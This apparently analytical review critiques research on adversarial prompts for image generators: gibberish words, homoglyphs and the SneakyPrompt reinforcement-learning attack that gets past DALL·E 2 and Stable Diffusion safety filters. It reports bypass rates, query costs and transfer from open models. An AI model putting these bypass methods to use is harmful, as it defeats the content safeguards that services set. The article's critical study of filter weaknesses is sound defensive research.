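These experiments used ResNet18 both to guide the search and to judge whether it had succeeded. A program that tests thousands of prompts for a low loss will favour pictures that ResNet18 wrongly accepts just as readily as pictures of the real target. The published samples show recognisable dogs and aircraft, but they don't establish what share of the successes a person would accept. An independent classifier, or a few people who don't know the target, could score the final pictures.

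A related problem is that a search can select prompts that succeed by luck. A prompt that produces the target in only 20% of its pictures has about a 6% chance of showing it in at least three out of five. If a search tests 100 such prompts, however, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The definition of success requires a majority of five pictures but does not require new ones. Generating 50 new pictures from each successful prompt would identify most of those that passed by luck, and would take little computation compared with the search.

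A search that uses all 5,000 allowed prompts generates 25,000 pictures for one target, and one that uses the 10,000 allowed with a contrary text generates 50,000. Maus and colleagues report that a run took 30 to 60 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and that all the experiments together took about 1,000 processor hours. A research group with its own copy of the model can afford that. On a paid service at an assumed two cents a picture, one search could cost $500 to $1,000, and thousands of odd prompts from a single account would be easy to notice. The researchers say they did not test DALL·E 2 or ChatGPT systematically because of the expense.

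They also note that the method needs a numerical score that can improve gradually, a limitation that matters more for filters than the first. A filter that only accepts or refuses gives the optimiser very little information, because all refused prompts get the same score.

An attacker could avoid the cost and the refusals by searching on an open model and then trying the result elsewhere. DebugML's *Adversarial Prompts*, a blog post by the same researchers, reports that the aircraft prompt found with Stable Diffusion also made DALL·E 2 draw planes instead of the ocean. As with Stable Diffusion, none of the four tokens produced planes on its own. The post concludes that restricting access to a model is not a sufficient defence. One prompt with three sample pictures shows that transfer can happen, but not how often. This prompt also contains a hint that any model trained on captions of old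 photographs might pick up. Measuring the rate would require running all the winning prompts on DALL·E 2 and counting how many still produced their targets.

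## Why a text encoder finds meaning in nonsense

Maus and colleagues found that four apparently unrelated tokens can make Stable Diffusion draw lizards, but their search doesn't show why. To explain their own gibberish, Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that CLIP's text encoder places "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird". This may well be true, but it leaves open the harder question of why the encoder puts the string there. DALL·E 2 draws from the encoded text, so almost any explanation of why the string produces birds would predict an encoding like that of a bird caption.

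There are four main possible explanations. A nonsense string may contain fragments of real words, or its letters may follow a pattern typical of some subject or language. The encoder may have learned foreign words and scripts from its training captions. Or the string may resemble nothing in the training data but have an embedding that happens to lie near a real concept. These explanations can overlap, since an encoder can learn what a fragment means from foreign captions.

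### Fragments of real words

If fragments give a made-up word its meaning, the word should keep working when the letters around the fragment change, and stop working when the tokenizer splits the fragment differently. The best evidence is that people have deliberately combined fragments into words that work, as Millière did with "uccoisegeljaros". The bird-family fragments in "Apoploe" are weaker evidence because he noticed them after the word had been found.

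A fragment doesn't have to suggest birds strongly. Suppose four fragments have embeddings of length 1, each with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to "bird", and the rest of each embedding is unrelated to the others. Adding the four gives a bird component of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and an unrelated component of √(4 × 0.91) ≈ 1.91. The sum's similarity to "bird" is then

1.2 / √(1.2² + 1.91²) ≈ 0.53

The bird components add up, while the unrelated parts mostly don't. A real encoder does much more than add vectors, but the example shows how several weak hints could produce a clear subject.

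A person can also spot "gel" in "uccoisegeljaros", but ignores it because the rest of the word doesn't fit. An experiment with ordinary English words suggests that DALL·E 2 is less selective. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave it the prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium". A person would settle on one meaning of "bat", but 11 of 12 pictures showed both the animal and a baseball bat. Across 17 prompts of this kind, 164 of 204 pictures (80%) showed both meanings of a word.

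A word could also change an object it did not describe. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced golden fish in all 12 pictures, while "A fish and an ingot" produced none. In six such pairs of prompts, the extra property appeared in 97.2% of the test pictures and 15.2% of the control pictures. In ten further pairs, the name of one object altered another object. For example, the word "zebra" led DALL·E 2 to put a pedestrian crossing on the street. These changes appeared in 92.5% of the test pictures and 6.6% of the control pictures. Rassin and colleagues chose the prompts to provoke these errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the controls show that the added words caused most of the errors.

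Spelling alone cannot explain one of their results. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, although it does not contain the word "crane". When the researchers removed the description of the bird's legs and neck, the effect disappeared.

Unlike people, DALL·E 2 therefore doesn't limit a word to one meaning. If it treats word fragments the same way, the pieces of a made-up word can influence the picture even though the whole word has no meaning. Rassin and colleagues did not test made-up words, and they could not tell whether the text encoder or the image generator caused the errors.

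### Letter patterns and the sounds of words

The second explanation predicts that an invented word can work without containing a piece of any real word, but that it will produce a general type of thing. This fits invented species names, which produce some organism or other. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a convincing Latin name nearly always contains fragments of real ones, such as "-us" or "-ensis".

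Research on sound symbolism offers a more controlled test. Most people match the invented word "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a round one. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, asked whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion make similar associations. They sorted letters by the sounds they usually stand for:

| Class | Consonants | Vowels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | p, t, k, s, h, x | e, i, a | kitaki |
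| Round | b, d, g, m, n, l | o, u, a | bodubo |

Every word has three syllables, and the third repeats the first. Six consonants and three vowels make 18 syllables per class, so each class has 18 × 18 = 324 words.

To score a word w, the researchers took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and ten such as "plump", and calculated the direction in CLIP's space that leads from the round group to the sharp group. The score is

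γ(w) = v(w) · a

where a is that direction and v(w) is the word's embedding, both scaled to length 1. For Stable Diffusion, v(w) comes from the average embedding of 50 pictures that it drew of an object with the invented word as its shape.

A randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round word 77% of the time with CLIP and 74% with Stable Diffusion, compared with 50% by chance. The letters therefore affect the pictures, but only moderately. When 75 people matched pairs of these words to Stable Diffusion's pictures, they were right 55% of the time. The 100 people who saw only "kiki" and "bouba" were right 73% of the time. A regression that allowed for differences between questions and participants gave higher estimates, 78% and 89% respectively.

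Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, repeated the test in a way closer to the experiments with people, and mostly found no effect. They showed pairs of drawings to two versions of CLIP. The drawings in each pair differed only in whether curves or straight lines joined the points. For each drawing, they took the label that CLIP rated most probable, and they counted a success only if both drawings in a pair received a fitting label. CLIP succeeded about 80% of the time with English adjectives, but was mostly at chance with invented words.

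In a second test, they placed a round shape and a jagged shape side by side and measured which one contributed more to CLIP's score for a word. A trial counted as a success only if the right shape contributed more for both "bouba" and "kiki", which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Neither version reliably did better than that.

Both studies can be right if letters shift an embedding only slightly. An average over hundreds of words can reveal a small shift, but a test based only on the top label may miss it. In the 2025 study, a few labels ranked first for most drawings, whatever the drawing's shape. The studies also used different versions of CLIP.

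Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the earlier method detects regularities in English vocabulary rather than sensitivity to sound. They point to a Japanese replication that did not find the expected effect. In Japanese, the supposedly sharp "p" often occurs in words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby). This objection matters less for adversarial prompts than for psychology, because a prompt's effect does not depend on whether the encoder learned the association from sounds or from spelling. Either way, the evidence supports a weak influence on shape and does not suggest that letter patterns alone could select a lizard rather than a dog.

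### Captions in other languages and scripts

The third explanation is that foreign pieces work because the encoder was trained on captions containing them. If so, even a single foreign letter could change a picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* with homoglyphs, characters from different scripts that look alike. The Latin A and the Greek capital alpha look nearly identical on a screen, but computers store them under different codes, so the encoder receives different input.

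When the "A" in the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" was the Latin letter, DALL·E 2 produced cities with a mixture of architectural styles. When it was the Greek letter, the cities looked traditionally Greek, and two of the four resembled Athens. When it was the Scandinavian Å, the cities were by the water. The article "A" adds almost nothing to the meaning of the sentence, so the script of the letter must have caused the change.

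The researchers then tested the encoder itself. For a word w associated with some culture, let s(w) be its average cosine similarity to a set of Latin characters minus its average similarity to a set of, say, Greek ones. The effect size d compares words for the two cultures:

d = (average s for Western words − average s for Greek words) / standard deviation of s over all the words

A value of 0 means no association, and the maximum is about 2. They ran the test on the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on M-CLIP, an encoder trained on a hundred languages:

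| Script | CLIP: d | CLIP: p-value | M-CLIP: d | M-CLIP: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

CLIP associated all five scripts with the matching cultures, and M-CLIP showed no significant association for any of them.

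Two interventions support the claim that the encoder causes the effect. Struppek and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of a Korean and a Latin character and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards Korean culture, though the text had not changed. The researchers also retrained only the text encoder to treat five look-alike characters as the Latin letter "o", and nearly all of the cultural shift disappeared.

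A letter can have different associations in different models. The letter ọ occurs in Vietnamese and in an alphabet for African languages. When it appeared in a prompt, DALL·E 2's pictures looked Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's looked African, perhaps because the two models' training captions used the letter differently.

M-CLIP's results suggest that more multilingual training weakens the link between a letter and a culture. An encoder trained on Greek captions about buses, cats and kitchens should be less likely to associate a Greek letter with Athens in particular. But the same training should strengthen the links between foreign words and pictures, which hybrid words depend on. A multilingual encoder could therefore be less sensitive to look-alike letters but more sensitive to hybrid words such as "uccoisegeljaros". The look-alike experiments don't test the effect on hybrid words.

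### Sequences that training never covered

Training captions cover only a tiny fraction of what a user can type. CLIP's tokenizer allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens. Even if CLIP's 400 million training captions were all distinct four-token sequences, they would cover only about one in 15 billion of these. The encoder still gives every other sequence an embedding, although training never directly checked those embeddings.

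If a nonsense prompt works only because its embedding happens to lie near a real concept, replacing one token should usually break it, and it should rarely work in another model. This explanation also requires the generator to draw recognisable things from embeddings that no training caption produced.

Work on drawing nonwords provides evidence on that last point. The aim of this research is to generate the picture that a person would imagine on hearing an invented word, usually by way of similar-sounding real words. A word that sounds like both "calf" and "cave" might call for a calf in a cave. Earlier researchers had replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder with one trained to place nonwords near words that sound alike. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, first tested what the unmodified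 Stable Diffusion draws from an embedding between two real nouns:

e = r · e_A + (1 − r) · e_B

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings for two randomly chosen nouns, and r sets how close the mixture is to the first. The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 1,000 pairs. At the midpoint, r = 0.5, for 62% of pairs, at least two of the ten pictures showed both things. For 86%, each thing appeared in at least two pictures, though not necessarily together. When one noun supplied 90% of the mixture, the share of pairs with at least two pictures showing both things fell to 14% or 26%, depending on which noun it was.

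Stable Diffusion can thus draw recognisable subjects from embeddings that do not correspond to any prompt. However, a midpoint between "armour" and "spider" is still close to two familiar concepts, and the embedding of an arbitrary string may not be close to any. Matsuhira and colleagues also identified the subjects with the same version of CLIP that guided the drawing, so CLIP's errors may also affect the scores.

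Evidence on how easily nonsense prompts break comes from language models. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used a gradient-based search to find gibberish that made four chatbots produce a chosen sentence word for word. Removing a single token left fewer than 20% of these prompts working, and removing punctuation left fewer than 3%. Image prompts may be more robust, because the chatbots had to reproduce a sentence exactly, while a picture of a lizard can vary slightly and still count.

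Yet the gibberish had some structure. One prompt meant to elicit a sentence about a street in Minneapolis included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". Cherepanova and Zou found that such trigger tokens were common, and that the prompts were less random than strings of random tokens and formed clusters in the models' internal representations. A search evidently uses meaningful tokens when they help, but the resulting combination may work only in its exact form.

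### Which experiment would separate them

Several explanations can account for the same prompt:

| Prompt | Best explanation | Also possible | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apoploe vesrreaitais" | Word fragments | Latin-looking letters | Same spelling, different tokens |
| "uccoisegeljaros" | Fragments learned from foreign captions | One strong piece | Each piece alone; an encoder trained only on English |
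| "rygamera pultris" | Letter patterns | Fragments of species names | Same spelling, different tokens |
| Greek letter in "A city" | Foreign captions | No obvious rival | An encoder trained on more Greek |
| "louisiana argonhilton deta" | Accidental position | Weak hints that add up | Replace tokens with related ones |

The most useful test changes a word's tokens but keeps its spelling. Someone with their own copy of Stable Diffusion can bypass the tokenizer and send tokens directly to the encoder, so they could break up "apo" and "plo" without changing a letter of "Apoploe". If the string produced birds before the change but not after, the fragments would be the likely cause. If it still produced birds, the encoder would be responding to something that depends less on how the word is split.

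The test needs real words as a control, because CLIP rarely received "bird" in pieces during training and might fail to recognise even that word when split. Training two encoders on the same captions with different tokenizers would be a cleaner test, but it would take more compute. Comparing DALL·E 2 with DALL·E mini would not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the two models also differ in other ways.

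Researchers could test the role of foreign captions by training an encoder only on English ones. Hybrid words should then mostly fail, but invented species names should still work because English captions also contain Latin names.

One could test the lizard prompt by replacing "louisiana" with "florida". Both places have warm swamps and many reptiles, so lizards should still appear often if the prompt works by adding up hints. If the prompt's embedding is near "lizard" by accident, most such replacements should fail to produce lizards. The test would need many prompts and replacements, because one token might have several associations.

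### Do larger encoders respond less?

A larger text encoder might learn to treat gibberish as meaningless, or it might learn more associations for each fragment. The measurements so far are mixed.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor ran their sound-symbolism test on four text-only encoders. The two smallest, which they list at 2 and 33 million parameters, scored 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. The larger two, at 82 and 109 million, scored 0.74 and 0.76, so they were more sensitive to the letters of invented words. But all four are small by current standards, and they differ in design as well as size.

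Cherepanova and Zou compared much larger models, although these generate text and do not serve as encoders for an image generator. The table gives the share of 200 harmless target sentences of each kind for which the search found working gibberish:

| Model | Parameters | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 30% | 13% | 13% |
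| Vicuna | 7 billion | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 71% | 44% | 35% |

The larger LLaMA was harder to manipulate than the smaller one, while the two Vicuna models showed no clear difference. Training mattered more than size here, since both Vicuna models were easier to manipulate than either LLaMA.

Results for whole image generators are harder to interpret. In preliminary tests by Rassin and colleagues, DALL·E mini did not draw two meanings of one word, and Stable Diffusion drew two meanings less often than DALL·E 2. The researchers suggest that the weaker models looked better only because they followed prompts less closely. In the sound-symbolism study, DeepFloyd-IF and Kandinsky scored 0.63 and 0.59, below Stable Diffusion's 0.74. But Alper and Averbuch-Elor generated one picture per word for these two and averaged 50 per word for Stable Diffusion. Averaging reduces random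 variation and probably raised Stable Diffusion's score.

Imagen would be a more direct test because it uses a language model in place of CLIP. Daras and Dimakis asked in 2022 whether it had a similar "hidden vocabulary", and Struppek and colleagues expected look-alike letters to affect it, but neither group tested it. Liu and colleagues tried hybrid words on a public re-implementation of Imagen, but they tried too few to establish a difference from DALL·E 2. To isolate the effect of encoder size, researchers would have to train the same generator with a small and a large version of one encoder, using the same captions, and test both resulting models on the same made-up words.

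## Reinforcement-learning token replacement against DALL·E 2

Yang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, wrote a program called SneakyPrompt to test whether an automatic search could get past a filter, which the search by Maus and colleagues never had to do. The program starts with a blocked prompt and replaces the words that seem to have triggered the filter. The researchers released a draft in May 2023, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a revised version for 2024.

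### A reward for passing the filter

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. In SneakyPrompt, an action is choosing a replacement for a blocked word. The agent has only black-box access, so it sees only the picture or refusal that each attempt returns.

Suppose a filter forbids dogs and blocks "The playful dog ran around the park, chasing after a frisbee". The agent might replace "dog" with "drinch" and submit the new sentence. If the filter blocks that too, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the number of queries. If the sentence passes but the picture shows a child with a frisbee, the agent receives a small reward. If the picture shows a dog, the agent receives a large reward and the search ends.

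The program compares the new picture with the text of the original prompt, because the service never delivered a picture for that prompt. It does this with a shadow encoder, a local text encoder that stands in for the online model's hidden one. DALL·E 2's encoder was not public, so Yang and colleagues used another version of CLIP. They also tested an identical and a different encoder against Stable Diffusion. Every search succeeded with both, after an average of 9.6 queries with the identical encoder and 9.5 with the different one. The identical encoder only brought the pictures somewhat closer to the intended content. Keeping the encoder secret therefore gives little protection if a similar one is public.

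In the draft, Yang and colleagues report that "shksje" worked in the frisbee sentence on the first attempt. The agent found "ficaT" for a cat with bright green eyes. CLIP converts text to lower case, so its encoder receives "ficat", and the tokenizer may split off "cat" as a separate token. The frisbee also suggests a dog, regardless of the invented word. All four cat and dog examples in the draft took one or two queries, while searches against the cat and dog filter averaged 17.25, so these examples are much easier than the typical case.

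To get past an image filter, the agent has to find a prompt whose picture matches "dog" according to CLIP but not according to the filter's classifier. Disguising the word in the prompt is not enough, because the filter checks the picture.

### Measuring whether the content survived

The researchers used two scores to measure how much of the intended content the pictures kept.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and a text. With the filter switched off, the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the original prompts scored 0.298 on average against those prompts. Pictures from the replacement prompts scored between 0.267 and 0.291, depending on the filter. These scores are close partly because the search used the CLIP score to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues give no score for unrelated pictures, so it is hard to judge whether a drop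 from 0.298 to 0.267 is small.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and the formula compares the average and the spread of the vectors in each set. If every vector were a single number and the numbers followed a bell curve, the formula would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. Sets with averages of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 would have an FID of 9 + 4 = 13. Identical sets have an FID of 0, and a lower figure means that the sets are more alike. The score doesn't reveal whether any particular picture kept its subject.

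### Results for seven filters

Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for forbidden images and 100 prompts about cats or dogs. They used these to test six filters on Stable Diffusion, as well as DALL·E 2 with its own filter. The draft and the revised version give the same results:

| Filter | Type | Original prompts blocked | New searches that passed | Average queries | Re-used prompts that passed |
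|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | Text-image | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Blocklist | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | Image | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| Classifier using CLIP embeddings | Image | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Cat and dog classifier | Image | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
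| DALL·E 2's own | Unknown | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

The attack bypassed the six Stable Diffusion filters 96.37% of the time on average, using an average of 14.68 queries. The blocklist was by far the easiest to bypass, taking about two attempts, even though the agent starts each search untrained and its first few replacements are close to random. Either the rest of the prompt often conveyed the subject, or the program accepted pictures that matched the original prompt only loosely.

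Stable Diffusion's own filter let through 37% of the original prompts. Each attempt starts from new noise, so a prompt that this filter blocks once may pass on a later attempt. If an unchanged prompt had a one in ten chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the picture would show what the user had asked for. A proper control would resubmit each blocked prompt unchanged, with as many attempts as the agent had. Yang and colleagues report no such control, so part of the success against the four filters that check pictures may come from repetition alone.

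For the revised version, the researchers also combined each Stable Diffusion filter with a second filter that rejects prompts containing non-English words, and limited the agent to common English words. The bypass rate for new searches fell from 78.84% to 73.61% against the text classifier and was 100% against the other five. The published figures for each filter show the average search growing from 14.7 to 17.2 queries, although the researchers mention a slightly larger increase of 3.11 queries. The attack therefore doesn't depend on gibberish, which probably explains why the cats and dogs in the revised version come from words such as "glucose" and "maintenance".

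### What the percentages count

The draft defines the bypass rate as successful prompts divided by total queries. The 57.15% reported for DALL·E 2 can't be such a rate. A search ends when it succeeds, so if a success takes 24.49 queries on average, no more than about 4% of queries can be successes. The 100% reported against Stable Diffusion's own filter doesn't fit the definition either, because it would mean that every search succeeded on its first query, and the average was 9.51 queries.

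In the revised version, Yang and colleagues kept the figures but changed the definition. The rate for new searches is now the number of adversarial prompts that bypass the filter divided by the total number of adversarial prompts. Taken literally, this definition would always give 100%, because they define an adversarial prompt as one that passes the filter. The figures make sense if the denominator is the number of searches, each of which ends with one prompt.

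The new definition also drops the draft's condition that the picture must keep its content. An unsuccessful search still returns the best picture it found, even if the match is poor. The 57.15% may therefore include pictures that passed the filter but lost much of what the original prompt described.

Even with searches as the denominator, a single run of 200 can't give exactly 57.15%, because 114 successes would be 57.0% and 115 would be 57.5%. Averaging several runs could produce that figure, but the researchers don't mention repeated runs. If it is based on 200 searches, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 64%.

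The same DALL·E 2 results look very different with other denominators:

| Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Searches, one for each original prompt | 57.15% |
| Queries sent during those searches | About 2.3% |
| Re-uses of prompts that had already passed | 100% |

The middle figure assumes that the average of 24.49 queries includes failed searches. If it covers only successful ones, the rate per query is lower. A developer trying to detect attacks should look at this rate, since an account that tries to get past the filter this way will have a long record of refusals. An attacker cares more about the cost of each success, which takes about 43 queries and so costs less than a dollar at the two cents a picture assumed earlier. A full search with the method of Maus and colleagues would cost hundreds of dollars.

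### Why re-used prompts pass some filters every time

A prompt filter gives the same result for the same text until the developer changes the filter, so a prompt that passed once will keep passing. This explains the 100% re-use rates for the blocklist and the text classifier. DALL·E 2's re-use rate follows the same pattern.

An image filter examines a new picture each time a prompt is used. If "The playful shksje ran around the park, chasing after a frisbee" produces pictures that pass the filter 70% of the time, the search could find this prompt on an attempt that passes, but later uses would still fail 30% of the time. The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion behaves the same way because it also examines only the picture.

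This gives image filters only a small advantage. If attempts are independent, a prompt with a 70% chance of passing will get at least one picture through in three attempts about 97% of the time.

The re-use rates exclude failed searches. For the text classifier, 78.84% of searches found a prompt that passed, and all of those prompts passed again. A randomly chosen original prompt therefore has about a 79% chance of yielding a prompt that still works on re-use. For DALL·E 2, the chance is about 57%. By this measure, the blocklist was the weakest of the seven filters, and DALL·E 2's filter and the cat and dog classifier (59%) did best.

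### How much content was left on DALL·E 2

Yang and colleagues conclude that a prompt which gets past DALL·E 2's filter once will keep producing forbidden images. The re-use rate supports the claim that such prompts keep passing, but the FID scores cast doubt on what the pictures showed. The researchers compared each set of generated pictures with about 40,000 real images of forbidden content, and used two other sets as reference points:

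| Set of generated pictures | FID against the real images |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion without a filter | 113 |
| Stable Diffusion, new searches | 132 |
| Stable Diffusion, re-used prompts | 169 |
| DALL·E 2, new searches | 187 |
| DALL·E 2, re-used prompts | 243 |
| Cats and dogs | 299 |

The Stable Diffusion figures in the second and third rows are for Stable Diffusion's own filter. On the FID scale, the pictures from re-used DALL·E 2 prompts are about 70% of the way from unfiltered output to pictures of cats and dogs, compared with 40% for the pictures from new searches. FID does not measure the percentage of content kept, so these positions are only a rough guide.

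Part of the increase in FID on re-use comes from selection. During a search, the agent keeps a picture that matches the original prompt well, and that picture may have been a lucky one. Re-using the prompt produces new pictures without this selection. With the blocklist, which doesn't examine pictures, every re-used prompt passed, yet the FID still rose from 129 to 158. The re-use figure is therefore a better guide to what a prompt normally produces.

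The FID of 243 has other possible explanations. The lowest reference point comes from Stable Diffusion, and DALL·E 2's pictures might have differed from the real images even without a filter or any replaced words. FID also tends to be higher for small sets of pictures, and the DALL·E 2 set may have been small. The published CLIP scores don't resolve this, because they cover five Stable Diffusion filters but not DALL·E 2. A better test would have been to ask people who hadn't seen the prompts whether each re-used prompt still produced the forbidden subject. Without such a test, the 100% is evidence only that the prompts kept passing the filter.

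### Compared with other searches

Yang and colleagues ran several other methods against Stable Diffusion's own filter. Brute-force search picks replacement words at random. Greedy search builds the replacement one token at a time, adding whichever token brings the text closest to the original, and beam search does the same with several candidates at once. TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, which are older attacks on text classifiers, make small changes to a text or substitute words that fit the context.

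| Method | New searches that passed | Average queries | Re-used prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Brute force | 100% | 1,094 | 61.35% |
| Beam search | 87.42% | 405 | 46.31% |
| Greedy search | 78.21% | 189 | 37.14% |
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 27.56 | 29.01% |
| TextBugger | 100% | 41.45 | 38.65% |
| BAE | 93.57% | 43.31 | 26.85% |

Random replacement also got past the filter every time, and its prompts were almost as reusable. SneakyPrompt's main advantage was needing less than a hundredth of the queries. It also kept more of the content, with an FID of 108 against unfiltered Stable Diffusion pictures, compared with 128 for random replacement.

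It isn't clear how much of the reduction in queries comes from learning. The agent starts untrained and receives only about ten rewards in an average search, which is few for a choice among thousands of tokens. It also stops when its rewards level off and returns the best picture so far, whereas brute force could continue for up to 5,000 queries. The researchers credit both the early stopping and the learning, but they don't report running brute force with the same stopping rules, which would separate the two effects.

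The older attacks usually passed once but did much worse on re-use. They were designed to mislead classifiers that always give the same answer to the same text, and their small changes may have passed only because of a favourable picture. The filter for non-English words also cut TextBugger's rate for new searches to 36.38%, because TextBugger relies on altered spellings. Prompts other researchers wrote by hand for Stable Diffusion passed 33% and 41% of the time on re-use. The two versions of the results differ mainly in the 33% figure, which the draft lists as the rate for first use, giving 23.51% for re-use.

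Against DALL·E 2, TextBugger succeeded 1% of the time and the other outside methods never succeeded. These results are stronger evidence for SneakyPrompt than those on Stable Diffusion, where several methods reached or approached 100% success. But they come from a single closed service, which the conference reviewers noted as a weakness. Yang and colleagues replied that many other services lacked a well-documented programming interface or charged too much.

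### Do larger filters resist better?

The researchers also claim that filters with more parameters are more robust on every measure. The claim rests mainly on the text classifier, which has about 67 million parameters and the lowest bypass rate of the six Stable Diffusion filters. But it stopped none of its re-used prompts, while the much smaller image filters stopped 28% to 41% of theirs.

The image filters don't follow the pattern either. The classifier that uses CLIP embeddings has about 216,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the ordinary image classifier, yet it took more queries to bypass (22.28 compared with 17.18). Its parameter count excludes the CLIP encoder, which processes the image first. Stable Diffusion's own filter is listed with zero parameters for the same reason. With the encoder included, these two would probably be the largest filters in the test.

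The text classifier also differs from the other filters in type, training data and input, so its size is only one possible reason for its result. To test the claim, researchers would have to train small and large versions of one classifier on the same data and attack both.

A related claim, that combining text and image information works better than using either alone, has similar problems. It relies partly on the comparison between Stable Diffusion's own filter and the blocklist. Stable Diffusion's filter took more queries to get past and stopped some re-used prompts, but it let through more than a third of the original prompts, while the blocklist stopped them all.

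### The companies' response and the end of DALL·E 2

Yang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, but received no response. Stability AI, which they contacted about Stable Diffusion, said it would like to work with them on more robust filters.

DailyAI's *SneakyPrompts can jailbreak Stable Diffusion and DALL-E* later reported that the paper's prompts no longer worked on DALL·E 2 and that neither company had announced a fix. Blocking the published strings alone could have produced this result, so the result doesn't show that a new search would have failed.

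OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI removed both from its API that day. Outside researchers can no longer repeat the DALL·E 2 experiment through the API or check what the re-used prompts produced. They can still repeat the Stable Diffusion tests, because the model, the six filters and SneakyPrompt's code are public.

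## Where prompt and image filters go wrong

DALL·E 2's filter blocked all of Yang and colleagues' original prompts, yet reworded versions of more than half of them got through. To describe such failures in general, take F(p) and G(p) as before, the filter's verdict and the generator's picture, and let B(x) = 1 if a picture x breaks the service's rules, and 0 if it doesn't. A filter can then make two kinds of error:

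- a miss, where F(p) = 0 and B(G(p)) = 1
- a false block, where F(p) = 1 and B(G(p)) = 0

Harmful pictures that get past a filter are easier to notice than false blocks, because someone receives the picture. When a prompt filter blocks a request, the generator never draws the picture, so nobody can tell whether it would have been harmless. To count false blocks, a developer has to switch the filter off and generate the pictures anyway.

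### Why a prompt filter can't avoid both errors

A prompt filter must make mistakes when it cannot distinguish a prompt that produces a forbidden picture from one that produces an allowed picture. Suppose a service forbids pictures of birds, and its blocklist matches neither "uccoisegeljaros", Millière's hybrid word for birds, nor the invented word "drinch". DALL·E 2 drew birds from "uccoisegeljaros"; suppose it draws a chair from "drinch". Passing all unlisted words would let the birds through, but blocking them all would also block the chair, new product names and typing errors.

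A trained filter has the same problem, though less obviously. It gives each prompt a score and blocks everything above a threshold. If a bird prompt and a harmless prompt get the same score, no threshold can separate them, even though the generator's encoder may give them very different embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, August 2026) named this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy and reported that it arises because the filter and generator process the same prompt with different objectives and representations.

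A discrepancy doesn't always cause a miss, since the filter may instead block a harmless prompt. But there are billions of billions of possible prompts, and a filter that passes most of the harmless ones will almost certainly pass some that produce pictures of birds. Giving the filter the generator's own text encoder would remove one source of discrepancy, but the picture also depends on random noise and on how the generator uses the embedding. For example, DALL·E 2 generated pictures of apples from the embedding of a photograph that CLIP had labelled "iPod".

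An image filter never reads the prompt, so it errs only when it misclassifies the picture.

### What each type misses and wrongly blocks

These invented examples again assume a service that forbids birds:

| Filter | A likely miss | A likely false block |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist with "bird" | "a robin on a branch" | "an empty bird cage" |
| Text classifier | A bird described in a language absent from its training data | "a robin-egg blue car" |
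| Embedding threshold on pictures | A small bird in a crowded street | A lizard on a branch |
| Image classifier | A bird in a medieval woodcut | A paper plane in flight |

A blocklist blocks some harmless prompts and allows some harmful ones because it matches words regardless of context. A text classifier can use the rest of the sentence, so it may block the robin prompt and allow the cage prompt. Its errors depend on the labelled prompts in its training data.

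An embedding threshold is a single number for each concept. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.9 blocked the bird, which scored 0.96, and passed the lizard, which scored 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would catch more unusual birds but would also block the lizard.

The threshold also applies to the picture as a whole. Suppose a picture shows a bird and a dog, and its embedding is the average of (3, 4) for the bird and (−3, 4) for the dog, which is (0, 4). The similarity between this embedding and the stored text (4, 3) is 12/20 = 0.6, so the picture passes even at the lower threshold. A real filter can fail in a similar way, although CLIP doesn't simply average the things in a picture.

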